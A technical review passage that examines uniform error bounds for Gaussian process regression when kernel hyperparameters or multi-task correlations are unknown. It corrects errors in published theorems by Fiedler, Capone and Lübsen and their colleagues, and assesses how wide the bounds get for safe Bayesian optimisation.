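Fiedler and colleagues wanted a guarantee for a fixed function, as robust control requires. Theorem 1 of their 2021 paper is the frequentist bound from the first section, with β computed from the determinant of the kernel matrix. Because β depends on the data, the user cannot compute the width before taking measurements, but this is not a problem when the controller is designed afterward. The theorem holds for any positive definite kernel, and the λ in the GP formulas need not equal the actual noise variance.

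The published formula for β multiplies the noise term by R, but the proof gives R/√λ. This error matters when λ is below 1. Fiedler and colleagues' 2024 formula includes the missing factor and a correspondingly larger determinant.

They tested the theorem with the previous section's set-up (50 functions of norm 2, each with 10,000 data sets of 50 measurements). The interval was −1 to 1, the noise standard deviation was 0.5, and λ was 0.5. With the correct kernel, a squared exponential with lengthscale 0.2, the multiplier β averaged 4.20 for δ = 0.1 and 4.88 for δ = 0.0001, and the band never failed. When they reduced β towards 2, the band failed in far more than 1% of the data sets for some functions, so the value of 2 that practitioners usually use was too small here. With a Matérn kernel, even β = 2 produced no failures.

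The reported multipliers match the uncorrected formula, which omits a factor. I estimate that the corrected formula would give multipliers of roughly 5.5 to 6.4, which are less attractive but still usable.

A companion result, Proposition 2, replaces βσ(x) with

B σ(x) + R ‖h‖ √( n + 2√(n ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ) ),

where n is the number of measurements. This can be much narrower. In the example with one seed, a lengthscale of 0.5 and B = 1, it increases the certified radius from 0.092 to 0.28 (own calculation), enough for two grid points on each side. But it requires independent noise and inputs fixed in advance, so it covers SafeOpt's first step and not the later ones, whose inputs depend on earlier measurements. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) extends bounds of this type to other noise distributions and replaces σ²(x) in the first term with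 the smaller σ²(x) − λ‖h‖². That term still includes a norm bound B.

### When the assumed lengthscale is too long

In the runs with a true lengthscale of 0.2 and an assumed lengthscale of 0.5, the multiplier β fell to between 3.88 and 4.64, because a longer lengthscale makes the kernel matrix's determinant smaller. Assuming too long a lengthscale therefore narrows the band by reducing both σ and β.

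| δ | Average multiplier | Functions, out of 50, that left the band more often than δ allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4.16 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 4.41 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 4.64 | 13 |

The count rises as δ falls because the band widens by only a fifth while the number of permitted failures drops from 1,000 to 1 in every 10,000. These multipliers also lack the factor 1/√λ and are about a fifth too small (own estimate), so the corrected theorem would have failed less often, though it is unclear by how much.

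The failures appeared with only one of two methods for generating test functions. The usual method adds up copies of the kernel centred at 5 to 200 random points, and none of its functions left the band too often. The other method combines up to 50 members of an orthonormal basis of the function space, with random coefficients, and produces functions with the same norm but sharper turns. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that a bound can look safe, or too cautious, merely because of how the experimenter generates the functions. The theorem has to hold for every function within the norm bound, including those that a random generator rarely produces.

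### The robust theorem and its three enlargements

Theorem 5 of the 2021 paper addresses such cases. It assumes that the function has norm at most B under the true kernel k̃, and that the two kernels never differ by more than ε̃:

|k(x, x′) − k̃(x, x′)| ≤ ε̃ for all x and x′.

The GP uses k. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all inputs and after every measurement,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β̃ √( σ²(x) + S²(x) ) + C(x) ‖y‖.

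The proof inserts the prediction that the true kernel would have made. Theorem 1 bounds the distance from f to that prediction, and C(x)‖y‖ bounds the distance from there to the user's own prediction. Every quantity that involves k̃ then has to give way to one that the user can compute, which enlarges the band in three ways:

1. **The noise variance in the multiplier rises from λ to λ + nε̃.** Theorem 1 would need the determinant for the true kernel matrix. Its entries differ from those of K by at most ε̃, so its eigenvalues exceed those of K by at most nε̃, and adding nε̃ to the diagonal compensates for this. Only β̃ changes. The formulas for μ and σ keep the original λ.
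2. **The posterior variance gains a term S².** It covers the difference between the posterior variances under the two kernels: S² = ε̃ + √n ε̃ ‖h‖ + (√n ε̃ + ‖κ‖) C.
3. **The band gains an offset C‖y‖.** Both predictions are weighted sums of the same measurements, and C limits the distance between the two sets of weights. Larger measured values therefore widen the band, which they never do in Theorem 1.

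The formula for C is

C = (1/λ + ‖(K + λI)⁻¹‖) (‖κ‖ + √n ε̃) + ‖(K + λI)⁻¹‖ √n ε̃.

Both the conference version and the preprint have K − λI in the last term. This is a misprint, since the proof in the supplement has K + λI. With the minus sign, C would be infinite whenever λ is an eigenvalue of K.

### A half-width of 95

Fiedler and colleagues repeated the experiment with the too-long lengthscale, this time using Theorem 5. The band contained all 50 functions in all 10,000 runs, for every δ. Its average width was 94.99 for δ = 0.1 and 97.49 for δ = 0.0001, which they describe as "some conservatism".

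The test functions had norm 2 under a kernel with unit variance, so even without any measurements, their values must lie between −2 and 2. Fiedler and colleagues use "width" to mean βσ, the distance from the prediction to the edge of the band, so the width of 95 is about 47 times the half-width of this trivial band. If 95 were the full width, it would still be about 24 times the trivial band's full width.

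They don't report which ε̃ they used. Squared-exponential kernels with lengthscales 0.2 and 0.5 differ by at most 0.59, at a distance of 0.42. With ε̃ = 0.59 and 50 measurements, nε̃ is about 30, which is 60 times the original λ. The theorem then gives a half-width of more than 300 (own estimate), so the reported half-width of 95 must come from a smaller ε̃ or other settings.

A smaller ε̃ would not have rescued the theorem, because its band always contains the trivial one. This takes three steps (own derivation):

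1. σ² is at least k(x, x) − ‖κ‖²/λ, and S² is at least ε̃ + ‖κ‖²/λ. Their sum is at least k(x, x) + ε̃, which is at least k̃(x, x).
2. β̃ is at least B, so the first part of the half-width is at least B√k̃(x, x). No function of norm B can take a larger value at x.
3. The offset C‖y‖ is at least |μ(x)|, so it makes up for the fact that the band is centred on μ(x) instead of zero.

The theorem is true, but it adds nothing to the norm bound for any value of ε̃. In the experiment, the band would have contained the true function whatever the noise. A safe exploration algorithm that used this band would certify an input only if every function of norm B were safe there, in which case it would need no measurements. In the example with one seed, the algorithm would not certify even the seed.

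The cause is one step in the proof, which bounds the difference between two inverse matrices by the sum of their norms. This bound is loose when ε̃ is small, because the two matrices are then close. As a result, C stays well above zero even at ε̃ = 0, where Theorem 5 should reduce to Theorem 1. Theorem 5 therefore does not support the abstract's claim that certain kernel errors cause "only graceful degradation".

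### A narrower band from the same assumption

The prediction under the true kernel is an unnecessary detour. A direct comparison of f(x) with μ(x) gives a much narrower band (own derivation). The error has two parts, f(x) − Σ hᵢf(xᵢ) and the weighted noise. The noise part involves only the assumed kernel, so the noise term of Theorem 1 covers it without any change. The other part is at most B times the square root of

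k̃(x, x) − 2 Σᵢ hᵢ k̃(x, xᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢhⱼ k̃(xᵢ, xⱼ).

This is the mean squared error from Beckers and colleagues without its noise term. If k̃ is replaced with k, the expression is at most σ²(x), and the replacement changes it by at most ε̃(1 + a)², where a = Σ|hᵢ| is the sum of the absolute weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B √( σ²(x) + ε̃(1 + a)² ) + (β − B) σ(x),

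where β is the corrected multiplier of Theorem 1. The band needs no offset and no increase in λ, and at ε̃ = 0 it is exactly the band of Theorem 1.

More data reduce σ but not ε̃. Among many measurements a is usually about 1, and the half-width then cannot fall below about 2B√ε̃. For two squared-exponential kernels with unit variance, this limit depends only on the ratio of their lengthscales:

| Ratio of lengthscales | ε̃ | Smallest half-width, as a multiple of B |
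|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| 1.1 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 1.41 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 0.59 | 1.54 |

The trivial band has a half-width of B, so the new band is informative only when ε̃ is below about a quarter, which means the lengthscales are within a factor of 1.4 of each other. To be useful for safety, it needs an ε̃ of perhaps 0.01, which means the lengthscale is known to about 1%. In the experiment with lengthscales 0.2 and 0.5, its half-width would be about 3.7, far below 95 but still larger than the trivial band's 2.

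Much of the remaining width comes from describing the mismatch with a single number. Two kernels with the same variance agree at distance zero, and at distance 0.1 the kernels with lengthscales 0.2 and 0.5 differ by 0.10, but a bound based on ε̃ assumes a difference of 0.59 at every distance. If the user can list the candidate kernels, it is better to compute the expression above for each one and take the largest value. In the example with one seed, at x = 0.1 and with B = 1, this bounds the part of the error not due to noise by 0.48, compared with 1.53 using ε̃ = 0.59.

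With the noise term of Proposition 2, which is valid for the first step, the lower bound at x = 0.1 is then 0.12, so the safe set grows by one grid point on each side. This guarantee holds for every lengthscale from 0.2 to 0.5. The norm bound must be almost perfect, though, because B is at least 1 and the lower bound reaches zero at B = 1.26. The noise term of Theorem 1 remains valid when inputs depend on earlier measurements, but it gives a lower bound of −0.33 even at B = 1, so exploration stops.

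### Where ε̃ could come from

Nobody can measure ε̃ directly, because it compares the assumed kernel with the true one, which is unknown. Within a family of kernels, a range for the hyperparameters gives a value for ε̃, as in the table. The signal variance needs a range too. If it may be 20% larger than assumed, ε̃ is at least 20% of the assumed variance, even if the lengthscale is right.

The ranges could come from knowledge of the physical system. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) develops a method that uses the distribution of a GP's maximum to turn prior knowledge into limits on the hyperparameters. Beckers and colleagues suggest statistical tests to remove unlikely kernels from the list. However, a few measurements near a seed can rarely rule out many kernels, and the bound would have to allow for the chance that a test removes the true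 one.

Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, criticize both proposals for offering no principled way to obtain the hyperparameter ranges or the candidate kernels. Fiedler and colleagues' theorem also requires B to bound the function's norm in the space defined by the true kernel, which a user who is unsure of the kernel can't identify.

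## Placing a hyperprior on the lengthscales

Capone, Lederer and Hirche get the range of lengthscales from the data. The user places a hyperprior on the lengthscales, the measurements update it, and the band has to be valid for every lengthscale that remains plausible. The band in their theorem is so wide that the seed in the running example is rejected, while the band in their experiments is much narrower than the theorem allows. A band of intermediate width is usable, but it offers a weaker kind of guarantee than the frequentist theorems.

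### From a hyperprior to a box of lengthscales

A hyperprior is a probability distribution over the hyperparameters, chosen before seeing any data. Capone and colleagues assume that the true lengthscales θ are drawn from a hyperprior p(θ), and that the function is then drawn from the GP with those lengthscales. For the moment, the signal and noise variances are known. The kernel must satisfy the same condition as in Bull's nesting lemma.

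By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of θ is proportional to p(θ) times the marginal likelihood p(y | θ), which measures how well the lengthscales θ predicted the measured values:

ln p(y | θ) = −½ ln det(K_θ + λI) − ½ yᵀ(K_θ + λI)⁻¹y − (n/2) ln 2π.

The term with yᵀ penalises lengthscales that fit the data poorly, and the determinant penalises models flexible enough to have produced almost any data.

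Most users maximise this expression and keep only the best θ. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) describes this as the typical procedure and keeps the hyperparameters fixed when it computes its error bounds. With few measurements, though, the likelihood is often nearly flat, because short and long lengthscales explain the data about equally well. The lengthscale in the best θ may then be far too long.

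Capone and colleagues keep a whole box of lengthscales, θ′ ≤ θ ≤ θ″ in every dimension, that holds at least 1 − δ of the posterior probability. Many boxes qualify, and they look for the one with the shortest diagonal. The probability inside a box rarely has a closed formula, so they suggest three ways to approximate it:

- Numerical integration works when there are only a few hyperparameters.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws many samples of θ from the posterior, and the user counts how many fall inside the box.
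- Laplace's method replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. It needs far fewer evaluations of the posterior, which helps with large data sets.

An alternative to the box method is a fully Bayesian GP, which averages the predictions over many sampled values of θ. It has to evaluate one GP per sample, whereas the box method takes about twice as much computation as a standard GP once the box is known. A short lengthscale with a posterior probability of 10% contributes only a tenth of the Bayesian average, but if it lies inside the box, the box method's band has to be valid for it.

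### From the box to a band

The user makes predictions with one set of working lengthscales θ₀ from the box, usually the ones with the highest likelihood. The true θ may lie anywhere else in the box, so the proof has to control three quantities:

1. **The standard deviation.** For every θ in the box, σ_θ(x) ≤ γ σ_θ′(x), where γ² = ∏ᵢ θ″ᵢ/θ′ᵢ. This follows from the same Fourier argument as the nesting lemma.
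2. **The prediction.** The posterior means for θ and θ₀ differ by at most 2γ (‖y‖/√λ) σ_θ′(x).
3. **The error under the true lengthscales.** With probability at least 1 − ρ, |f(x) − μ_θ(x)| ≤ β σ_θ(x) at all inputs. On a finite grid β is the same for every θ, such as the 3.04 that covers 21 points. Otherwise the user takes the largest β in the box.

Adding these up gives the main theorem. With probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − ρ), at all inputs,

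|f(x) − μ_θ₀(x)| ≤ γ (β + 2‖y‖/√λ) σ_θ′(x).

If δ and ρ are both 5%, the guarantee holds with a probability of about 90%.

Capone and colleagues say that the method extends easily to unknown signal and noise variances, because the posterior variance increases with both. The user adds them to the box and computes σ with their upper limits. However, the data term 2‖y‖/√λ decreases with the noise variance λ and would need its lower limit, so not knowing λ widens the band through both σ and the data term.

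*Error Bounds for Kernel-Based Linear System Identification with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2023) applies the same method to linear dynamical systems. It finds a high-probability box of hyperparameters and takes the largest posterior variance inside it, using a constant hyperprior if the user has no prior information. The largest variance has a formula for two kernels common in that field, but for others the user has to search the box numerically.

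### The data term rejects the seed

In the example with one seed, suppose the box runs from 0.2 to 0.5, the working lengthscale is 0.5 and β = 2. Then γ = √2.5 = 1.58. The single measurement y = 1 has a noise standard deviation of 0.1, so the data term is 20 and the multiplier is 1.58 × (2 + 20) = 34.8. At the seed, σ is 0.0995, which gives a half-width of 3.46. The lower bound is −2.47, so the algorithm would not certify the one input known to be safe. The GP's own band with β = 2 had a half-width of only 2 before any measurement.

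More measurements do not help (own calculation). With unit prior variance, n measurements cannot reduce σ(x) below √(λ/(n + λ)), wherever they lie. Multiplying this by the data term gives a half-width of at least

2γ ‖y‖ / √(n + λ),

which is about 2γ times the root mean square of the measured values. If all measurements in the example are close to 1, the half-width never falls below 3.1. With a safety threshold of zero, the band can certify only inputs whose predicted value is more than twice the typical size of the data. Subtracting a constant from the data would make ‖y‖ smaller, but the theorem requires the user to fix that constant in advance.

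The published proof of the data term also wrongly bounds the squared norm of a difference by the sum of the two squared norms, which fails when the two functions have a negative inner product. The result still holds because another step is looser than necessary. A corrected argument replaces 2γ‖y‖/√λ with the smaller √(γ² + 1) ‖y‖/√λ (own derivation), but the corrected bound still rejects the seed.

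Capone and colleagues recognise that the data term is large. They point out that it only covers the difference between two posterior means, μ_θ and μ_θ₀, which the user can compute. If these means are close for every θ in the box, a smaller number can replace the data term. The bound still holds with the same probability, since the means depend only on data the user already has, but the user has to search the box thoroughly. In the example, the posterior means at the seed agree for every lengthscale, and at x = 0.1 they range from 0.87 to 0.97.

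### A shorter lengthscale never reduces σ

The factor γ in front of β is also larger than necessary. In Capone and colleagues' experiments with the squared-exponential kernel, the variance inequality always held with γ = 1. *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (Capone, Hirche and Pleiss, 2023) assumes the same property and again reports no violations.

For this kernel, the property can be proved (own derivation). Take the input x as the origin and divide a factor exp(−|xᵢ|²/(2ℓ²)) out of each row and column of the kernel matrix. The posterior variance then becomes

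σ²(x) = 1 − 1ᵀ(E + λD)⁻¹1,

where 1 in the product is a vector of ones, E has entries exp(xᵢ·xⱼ/ℓ²), and D is diagonal with entries exp(|xᵢ|²/ℓ²). Shortening ℓ increases every entry of D. It also adds to E a matrix without negative eigenvalues, because the power series of the exponential function has only positive coefficients. The inverse can therefore only become smaller, and σ²(x) can only grow. The argument also works with a separate lengthscale for each dimension.

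A user with a squared-exponential kernel can therefore set γ = 1 in front of β without losing the guarantee, but still has to add the difference between the posterior means. The table compares the versions of the band in the example (own calculation).

| Version of the band | Lower bound at x = 0 | Lower bound at x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Published theorem, multiplier 34.8 | −2.47 | −15.7 |
| γ = 1 in front of β and the smaller data term, multiplier 20.7 | −1.07 | −8.94 |
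| Computed difference between the means, γ = 1.58 | 0.68 | −0.64 |
| Computed difference between the means, γ = 1 | 0.79 | −0.08 |
| No allowance for the means, γ = 1, multiplier 1.41 | 0.85 | 0.29 |

The fourth row gives the narrowest band in the table that keeps the guarantee. It certifies the seed but not x = 0.1, and its lower bound of −0.08 equals the one we got in the first section by requiring safety under both lengthscales. The fifth row uses the settings of the published experiments. It certifies x = 0.1, where a function with lengthscale 0.2 would be negative with probability about 3%.

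### Violation rates in the experiments

In their experiments, Capone and colleagues set the multiplier to √2, so their band extends 1.41 standard deviations to each side. They consider the theorem's own values too conservative for practical use. They also set γ = 1 and leave out the difference between the posterior means, so the only part of the method they keep is the replacement of σ_θ₀ with σ_θ′. The experiments therefore test whether a cautious lengthscale makes a conventional band more reliable, and they do not test the theorem.

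The first test used a function drawn at random from a GP. The new band contained the function even when measurements were few or unevenly spread, while the bands from the standard and fully Bayesian GPs missed parts of it until the data covered the whole domain.

The main test used four public data sets, with uniform hyperpriors and δ = 0.05 in most cases. The table gives the share of test points outside the band, averaged over 100 random splits (10 for Sarcos, a set of robot-arm measurements with 21 input dimensions).

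| Data set and number of measurements | Proposed band | Standard GP | Fully Bayesian GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, 50 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Boston house prices, 450 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Mauna Loa CO₂, 50 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Mauna Loa CO₂, 300 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Wine quality, 200 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wine quality, 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Sarcos, 850 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
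| Sarcos, 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.98 | not run |
| Sarcos, 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.97 | not run |

The proposed band does at least as well as the others in every row. But a band of 1.41 standard deviations should miss about 16% of points even if the model is right, so these miss rates are weak evidence about a theorem that guarantees the band contains the whole function. On the Boston data, the proposed band missed more than 16% of the points, and its miss rate rose with more data.

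The way the paper counts violations may explain part of this. Its formula checks whether noisy test values fall inside a band meant for the noiseless function. As data accumulate, σ shrinks but the noise does not, so even a perfect GP would eventually fail this check at most points. This may also have raised the standard GP's violation rate on Sarcos.

For the two largest Sarcos sets, Capone and colleagues centred a normal hyperprior on the best-fitting hyperparameters rather than fixing one in advance, and chose its width by a rule that makes the posterior well-behaved. They did this because the likelihood was so flat in some directions that Laplace's method would have produced an extremely wide box, extending to negative lengthscales. They note that a narrower hyperprior leads to a less conservative box. The theorem does not cover a hyperprior chosen from the same data, so its guarantee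 does not apply to the good results in the last two rows.

The kernel for the Mauna Loa data had 20 periodic components with fixed frequencies. The hyperparameter box covered only the lengthscales and variances, so the uncertainty band did not allow for errors in the frequencies.

The last experiment was a control task. A simulated one-link robot arm had to move to a target position, and three GPs learned its dynamics from only 10 measurements. The controller corrected errors more forcefully wherever the band was wide. Across 100 runs from random starting positions, it met the required accuracy with the new band, but not with the bands of the standard or fully Bayesian GPs. More forceful corrections use more energy and may strain the motor. In safe exploration, a wide band would instead make the safe set smaller, so this result does not show that the new band is narrow enough for exploration.

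### Measuring the width

Widening the band can always lower the violation rate, and the 2022 paper does not report widths. The 2023 paper reports them in a comparison between the 2022 method and a new one by two of the same researchers and Geoff Pleiss. The new method fits a second set of hyperparameters, used only for the width, so that the desired share of held-out measurements falls inside the band. The researchers set both methods to produce intervals that contain all the data, and repeated each experiment 10 times.

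| Data set | Width, hyperprior method | Width, calibrated method | Violation rate, hyperprior method | Violation rate, calibrated method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 28.3 | 1.2 | 0.0002 | 0.0038 |
| Car fuel consumption | 24.1 | 1.7 | 0.0065 | 0.0040 |
| Wine quality | 24.8 | 4.7 | 0.0010 | 0.0007 |

The hyperprior method's intervals were 5 to 24 times as wide, yet they failed slightly more often on two of the three data sets. The paper attributes the difference to the hyperprior method being "purely Bayesian", which makes it depend heavily on the prior, and to its symmetric intervals. Symmetry cannot explain much of the difference, because making an interval symmetric about the prediction at most doubles its width.

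However, the calibrated method is no substitute in safe exploration. Its guarantee applies to a random test point from the same distribution as the held-out data, and it allows a chosen fraction of such points to fall outside the bounds. Safe exploration requires a bound at inputs beyond those already measured, where there is no held-out data.

*Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (Liu and Kok, 2025) compares a new kind of bound with several baselines, including the 2022 hyperprior method. Each method's score is the average width of its band, as a multiple of the range of the data, times a penalty that grows exponentially when coverage falls short of its target. Lower scores are better. At a target of 99%, the hyperprior method scored 0.53 on Sarcos, close to the best score of 0.40 and well below the standard GP's 2.03. It scored 8.41 on an earthquake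 data set, where the best score was 2.69, and 1,762 on the Mauna Loa data, where the best was 0.24.

One of the two poor scores comes from an overly wide band and the other mostly from poor coverage (own calculation). On the earthquake data, the score is 8.41 for targets of 90%, 95% and 99%. A penalty for poor coverage would have changed with the target, so there was none, and the band was on average more than eight times as wide as the range of the data. On Mauna Loa, the score falls by a factor of 7.4 when the target drops from 99% to 95%, and by a further factor of 11.6 when it drops to 90%. The penalty formula gives 7.4 and about 12, so the score mostly reflects poor coverage, which must have been below 90%.

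Liu and Kok took the hyperparameter ranges from the earlier paper where they could, and otherwise from similar data sets. They used a squared-exponential kernel throughout, without the periodic components that Capone and colleagues had used for the seasonal CO₂ data. The results therefore show how the band performs when the ranges or the kernel do not suit the data, in which case it can be far too wide or too narrow.

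### A guarantee for the average function

The probability (1 − δ)(1 − ρ) is an average over functions, as in the Bayesian interpretation from the first section, but here it is also over lengthscales.

Suppose a manufacturer knows that the performance function has lengthscale 0.5 for 95% of its drones and 0.2 for the other 5%. With δ = 0.05, the box may contain only the value 0.5. After one measurement of 1 at the seed, the band with β = 2 certifies x = 0.2 as safe. The chance that this setting is unsafe is about 2% across all drones (own calculation), but 23% for a drone with the short lengthscale. The manufacturer may find the average risk acceptable, but the theorem also allows the much higher risk to the owners of short-lengthscale drones.

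A frequentist version would avoid this, but Capone and colleagues see no direct way to build one, because the frequentist theorems do not allow for a distribution over hyperparameters. It is also hard to define what such a distribution would describe. By the nesting lemma, a fixed function that fits one lengthscale also fits every shorter one, so it has no single true lengthscale.

The theorem also covers only one data set at a time. Choosing inputs based on earlier measurements doesn't invalidate the theorem in the Bayesian setting, because the posterior depends only on the data, not on why the user collected them. But if an algorithm computes a new band after each of 30 flights, any of the 30 bands can fail. Dividing a total failure probability of 10% equally among them allows each band only 0.33%, which requires a larger β and a larger box.

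### One input gives no information about the lengthscale

SafeOpt usually starts from a single seed. If all measurements are at the same input, every entry of the kernel matrix equals the signal variance, whatever the lengthscale. The marginal likelihood therefore doesn't depend on the lengthscale, and the posterior over lengthscales equals the hyperprior, however many times the algorithm measures the seed. When the algorithm decides whether its first step away from the seed is safe, its only information about the lengthscale is the hyperprior.

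In the example, take a uniform hyperprior from 0.2 to 0.5 and the narrowest guaranteed band, with β = 2. If δ = 0.05, a box can leave out the shortest 5% of lengthscales and start at 0.215. The certified radius is then 0.099, which falls just short of the next grid point at 0.1, so exploration stops. If δ = 0.06, the box can start at 0.218, the radius rises to just over 0.1, and exploration continues (own calculation).

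The box could instead leave out the longest lengthscales and run from 0.2 to 0.482. It would also hold 94% of the probability, but the algorithm would then certify nothing beyond the seed. Both boxes are equally long, so the shortest-diagonal rule does not determine which one to use. With a flat hyperprior, the user has to choose which end to drop, and that choice determines whether the algorithm can explore.

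A uniform hyperprior over a wide range puts most of its probability on long lengthscales. The published hyperprior for Boston is uniform from 0.1 to 100, so it puts 99% of its probability on lengthscales above 1.1. A hyperprior uniform in the logarithm of the lengthscale over the same range would put a third of its probability below 1. Until the data are informative, a 95% box under the published hyperprior could run from 0.1 to 95 or from 5.1 to 100. The theorem applies to both boxes, although their shortest lengthscales differ by a factor of about 50.

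### A smooth region can hide a bump

Once the algorithm has measured several inputs, the posterior responds to the data but can settle on the wrong value. This happened in the first experiment by Berkenkamp and colleagues, which used a nearly linear function with a single bump. Most of the measurements came from the linear part, and the band of two standard deviations, averaged over posterior samples, missed the bump.

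They attribute the failure to the model, not the estimation method. Functions drawn from a GP with a kernel of this type vary at a similar rate everywhere, so under the model, measurements from one region are evidence about the whole domain. A function with one bump can have a moderate RKHS norm yet be a very unlikely draw from the GP. A theorem that averages over draws from the GP can hold even if its bounds exclude such a function, whereas a frequentist theorem with the right B has to cover it.

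For a safety function, the danger is a dip. In the example, suppose the algorithm has managed to measure x = 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and found 1 each time. Compared with the hyperprior, two such measurements multiply the odds of a lengthscale of 0.5 against one of 0.2 by about 2.1, and three multiply them by about 4 (own calculation). These factors are the same whether or not the function has a narrow dip at x = 1.

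More measurements from the flat region push the posterior further towards long lengthscales. The box eventually excludes the short ones, so the uncertainty bounds narrow and the safe set grows faster as the algorithm approaches the dip. A smaller δ keeps the short lengthscales in the box for longer, but enough flat data will remove them for any fixed δ. Protecting against a dip that hasn't been measured yet therefore still requires a fixed lower limit on the lengthscale, and that limit makes the certified radius small.

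## Unknown correlations between a simulator and the real system

A small certified radius matters less if a simulator can provide information about the region beyond it. Engineers often have a simulation of the system they are tuning, and a simulated crash does no damage. A GP can learn from both the simulator and the real system, but this adds a hyperparameter, the correlation between them. If the assumed correlation is too high, simulator data narrow the uncertainty band around the real system's performance more than is justified. *Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler, 2023) extends Capone and colleagues' hyperprior method to unknown correlations. The conference version is *Towards safe multi-task Bayesian optimization* (2024).

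### One kernel for two sources

Write f₁ for the real system's performance and f₂ for the simulator's. The multi-task kernel multiplies an ordinary kernel by an entry of a correlation matrix Σ:

cov(fₛ(x), fₜ(x′)) = Σₛₜ k(x, x′).

With two sources, Σ has ones on the diagonal and the correlation r off the diagonal. The formulas for μ and σ stay the same, with the measurements from both sources stacked in y. The model assumes that r is the same at every input and that both functions have the same lengthscale.

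Suppose the simulator has been measured once, at x, and the real system has not been measured. With unit prior variance and a noise variance of 0.01, the posterior variance of f₁(x) is 1 − r²/1.01. The last column of the table uses the earlier example with one seed, a lengthscale of 0.5 and β = 2, and adds one simulator measurement, with value 1, at x = 0.3, the first grid point that could not be certified from the real measurement (own calculation).

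| Correlation r | Posterior variance of f₁(x) | σ | Lower bound at x = 0.3, with the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 | −0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

At r = 0.9, the simulator measurement brings x = 0.3 into the safe set, as would any correlation above about 0.72. More simulator runs at the same input add little, because even if f₂ were known perfectly, f₁ would still have a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) until someone measures the real system.

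If the true correlation is 0.5 and the user assumes 0.9, the model's σ at x is 0.44 after the simulator measurement there, but the root mean squared error is 0.95. The measurement barely reduces the error, and the band is less than half as wide as it should be.

The error can also affect the whole domain. If a noiseless simulator returns 1 at every grid point, the lower bound on f₁ far from the seed is r − 2√(1 − r²), which is positive for r above 0.894. A user who assumes r = 0.9 would then certify every input as safe after a single real measurement. If the true correlation is 0.5, each input far from the seed has a 28% chance of being unsafe (own calculation).

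### Ordering correlation matrices

The hyperprior method relied on a shorter lengthscale in any dimension being the cautious choice. Correlations can't be ordered this way across all sources. Raising r makes the difference f₁ − f₂ less variable but the sum f₁ + f₂ more variable, so neither a higher nor a lower r is the cautious choice for every purpose.

Lübsen and colleagues replace the componentwise order with a single number,

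h(Σ′, Σ) = the largest eigenvalue of Σ′⁻¹Σ.

The quantity h(Σ′, Σ) is the smallest number c for which cΣ′ − Σ has no negative eigenvalue. By the Schur product theorem, this factor also works for the full kernel matrices, whatever the inputs, so σ_Σ(x) ≤ γσ_Σ′(x) whenever γ² ≥ h(Σ′, Σ). For two sources with correlations r′ and r, h is the larger of (1 + r)/(1 + r′) and (1 − r)/(1 − r′).

The user places a hyperprior on positive definite correlation matrices, updates it with the data and draws posterior samples by MCMC. Comparing the samples gives the matrix Σ′, which the GP uses for σ, and the matrix Σ″, which defines the boundary of the set of plausible matrices. This set contains every Σ with h(Σ′, Σ) ≤ h(Σ′, Σ″) and must hold at least 1 − δ of the posterior probability.

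For two sources, the set is an interval of correlations [a, b], and the best choice of Σ′ gives γ² = 1 + (b − a)/2 (own derivation). For correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, this Σ′ has r′ = 0.58 and γ is 1.10, so this factor widens the band only slightly.

### The theorem and its two costs

Lübsen and colleagues assume that the functions are a random draw from the multi-task GP, with Σ drawn from the hyperprior. They also assume a known β that would cover all inputs with probability 1 − ρ if Σ were known. The posterior mean μ may use any matrix from the plausible set. With probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − ρ), at all inputs,

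|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ (γβ + 2τ‖y‖/√λ) σ_Σ′(x),

where τ² is the largest value of h(Σ″, Σ) over the set. As with lengthscales, γ corrects the standard deviation, and the data term covers the error in the prediction. Only Σ is uncertain here, but Lübsen and colleagues say that a user can combine the result with the earlier one to cover unknown lengthscales.

The value of τ depends on which endpoint of the interval the user calls Σ″. For correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, τ is 1.13 if Σ″ has correlation 0.5 and 2.24 if it has correlation 0.9, although both choices describe the same set. The proof can use γ instead of τ, because it compares norms under Σ′ and γ already bounds that comparison (own derivation).

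Even so, the data term is far too large. In the example with one real and one simulated measurement, the multiplier is at least 33, and the lower bound at the seed is about −2.3. Simulator data make this worse, because every simulated value adds to ‖y‖ while σ at a real input still depends mainly on real measurements. With 15 simulator runs per real measurement, the half-width is at least about 8 times the root mean square of the data, compared with about 2 times with real measurements alone (own calculation).

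Even without the data term, γσ_Σ′(x) is at least as large as σ_Σ(x) for every plausible Σ, so a set that includes zero correlation gives a band at least as wide as the one from real data alone. In the example, ignoring the simulator gives a lower bound of −0.29 at x = 0.3. A correlation range from 0 to 0.9 gives γ = 1.20 and lowers the bound to −0.42, while a range from 0.5 to 0.9 raises it to −0.19.

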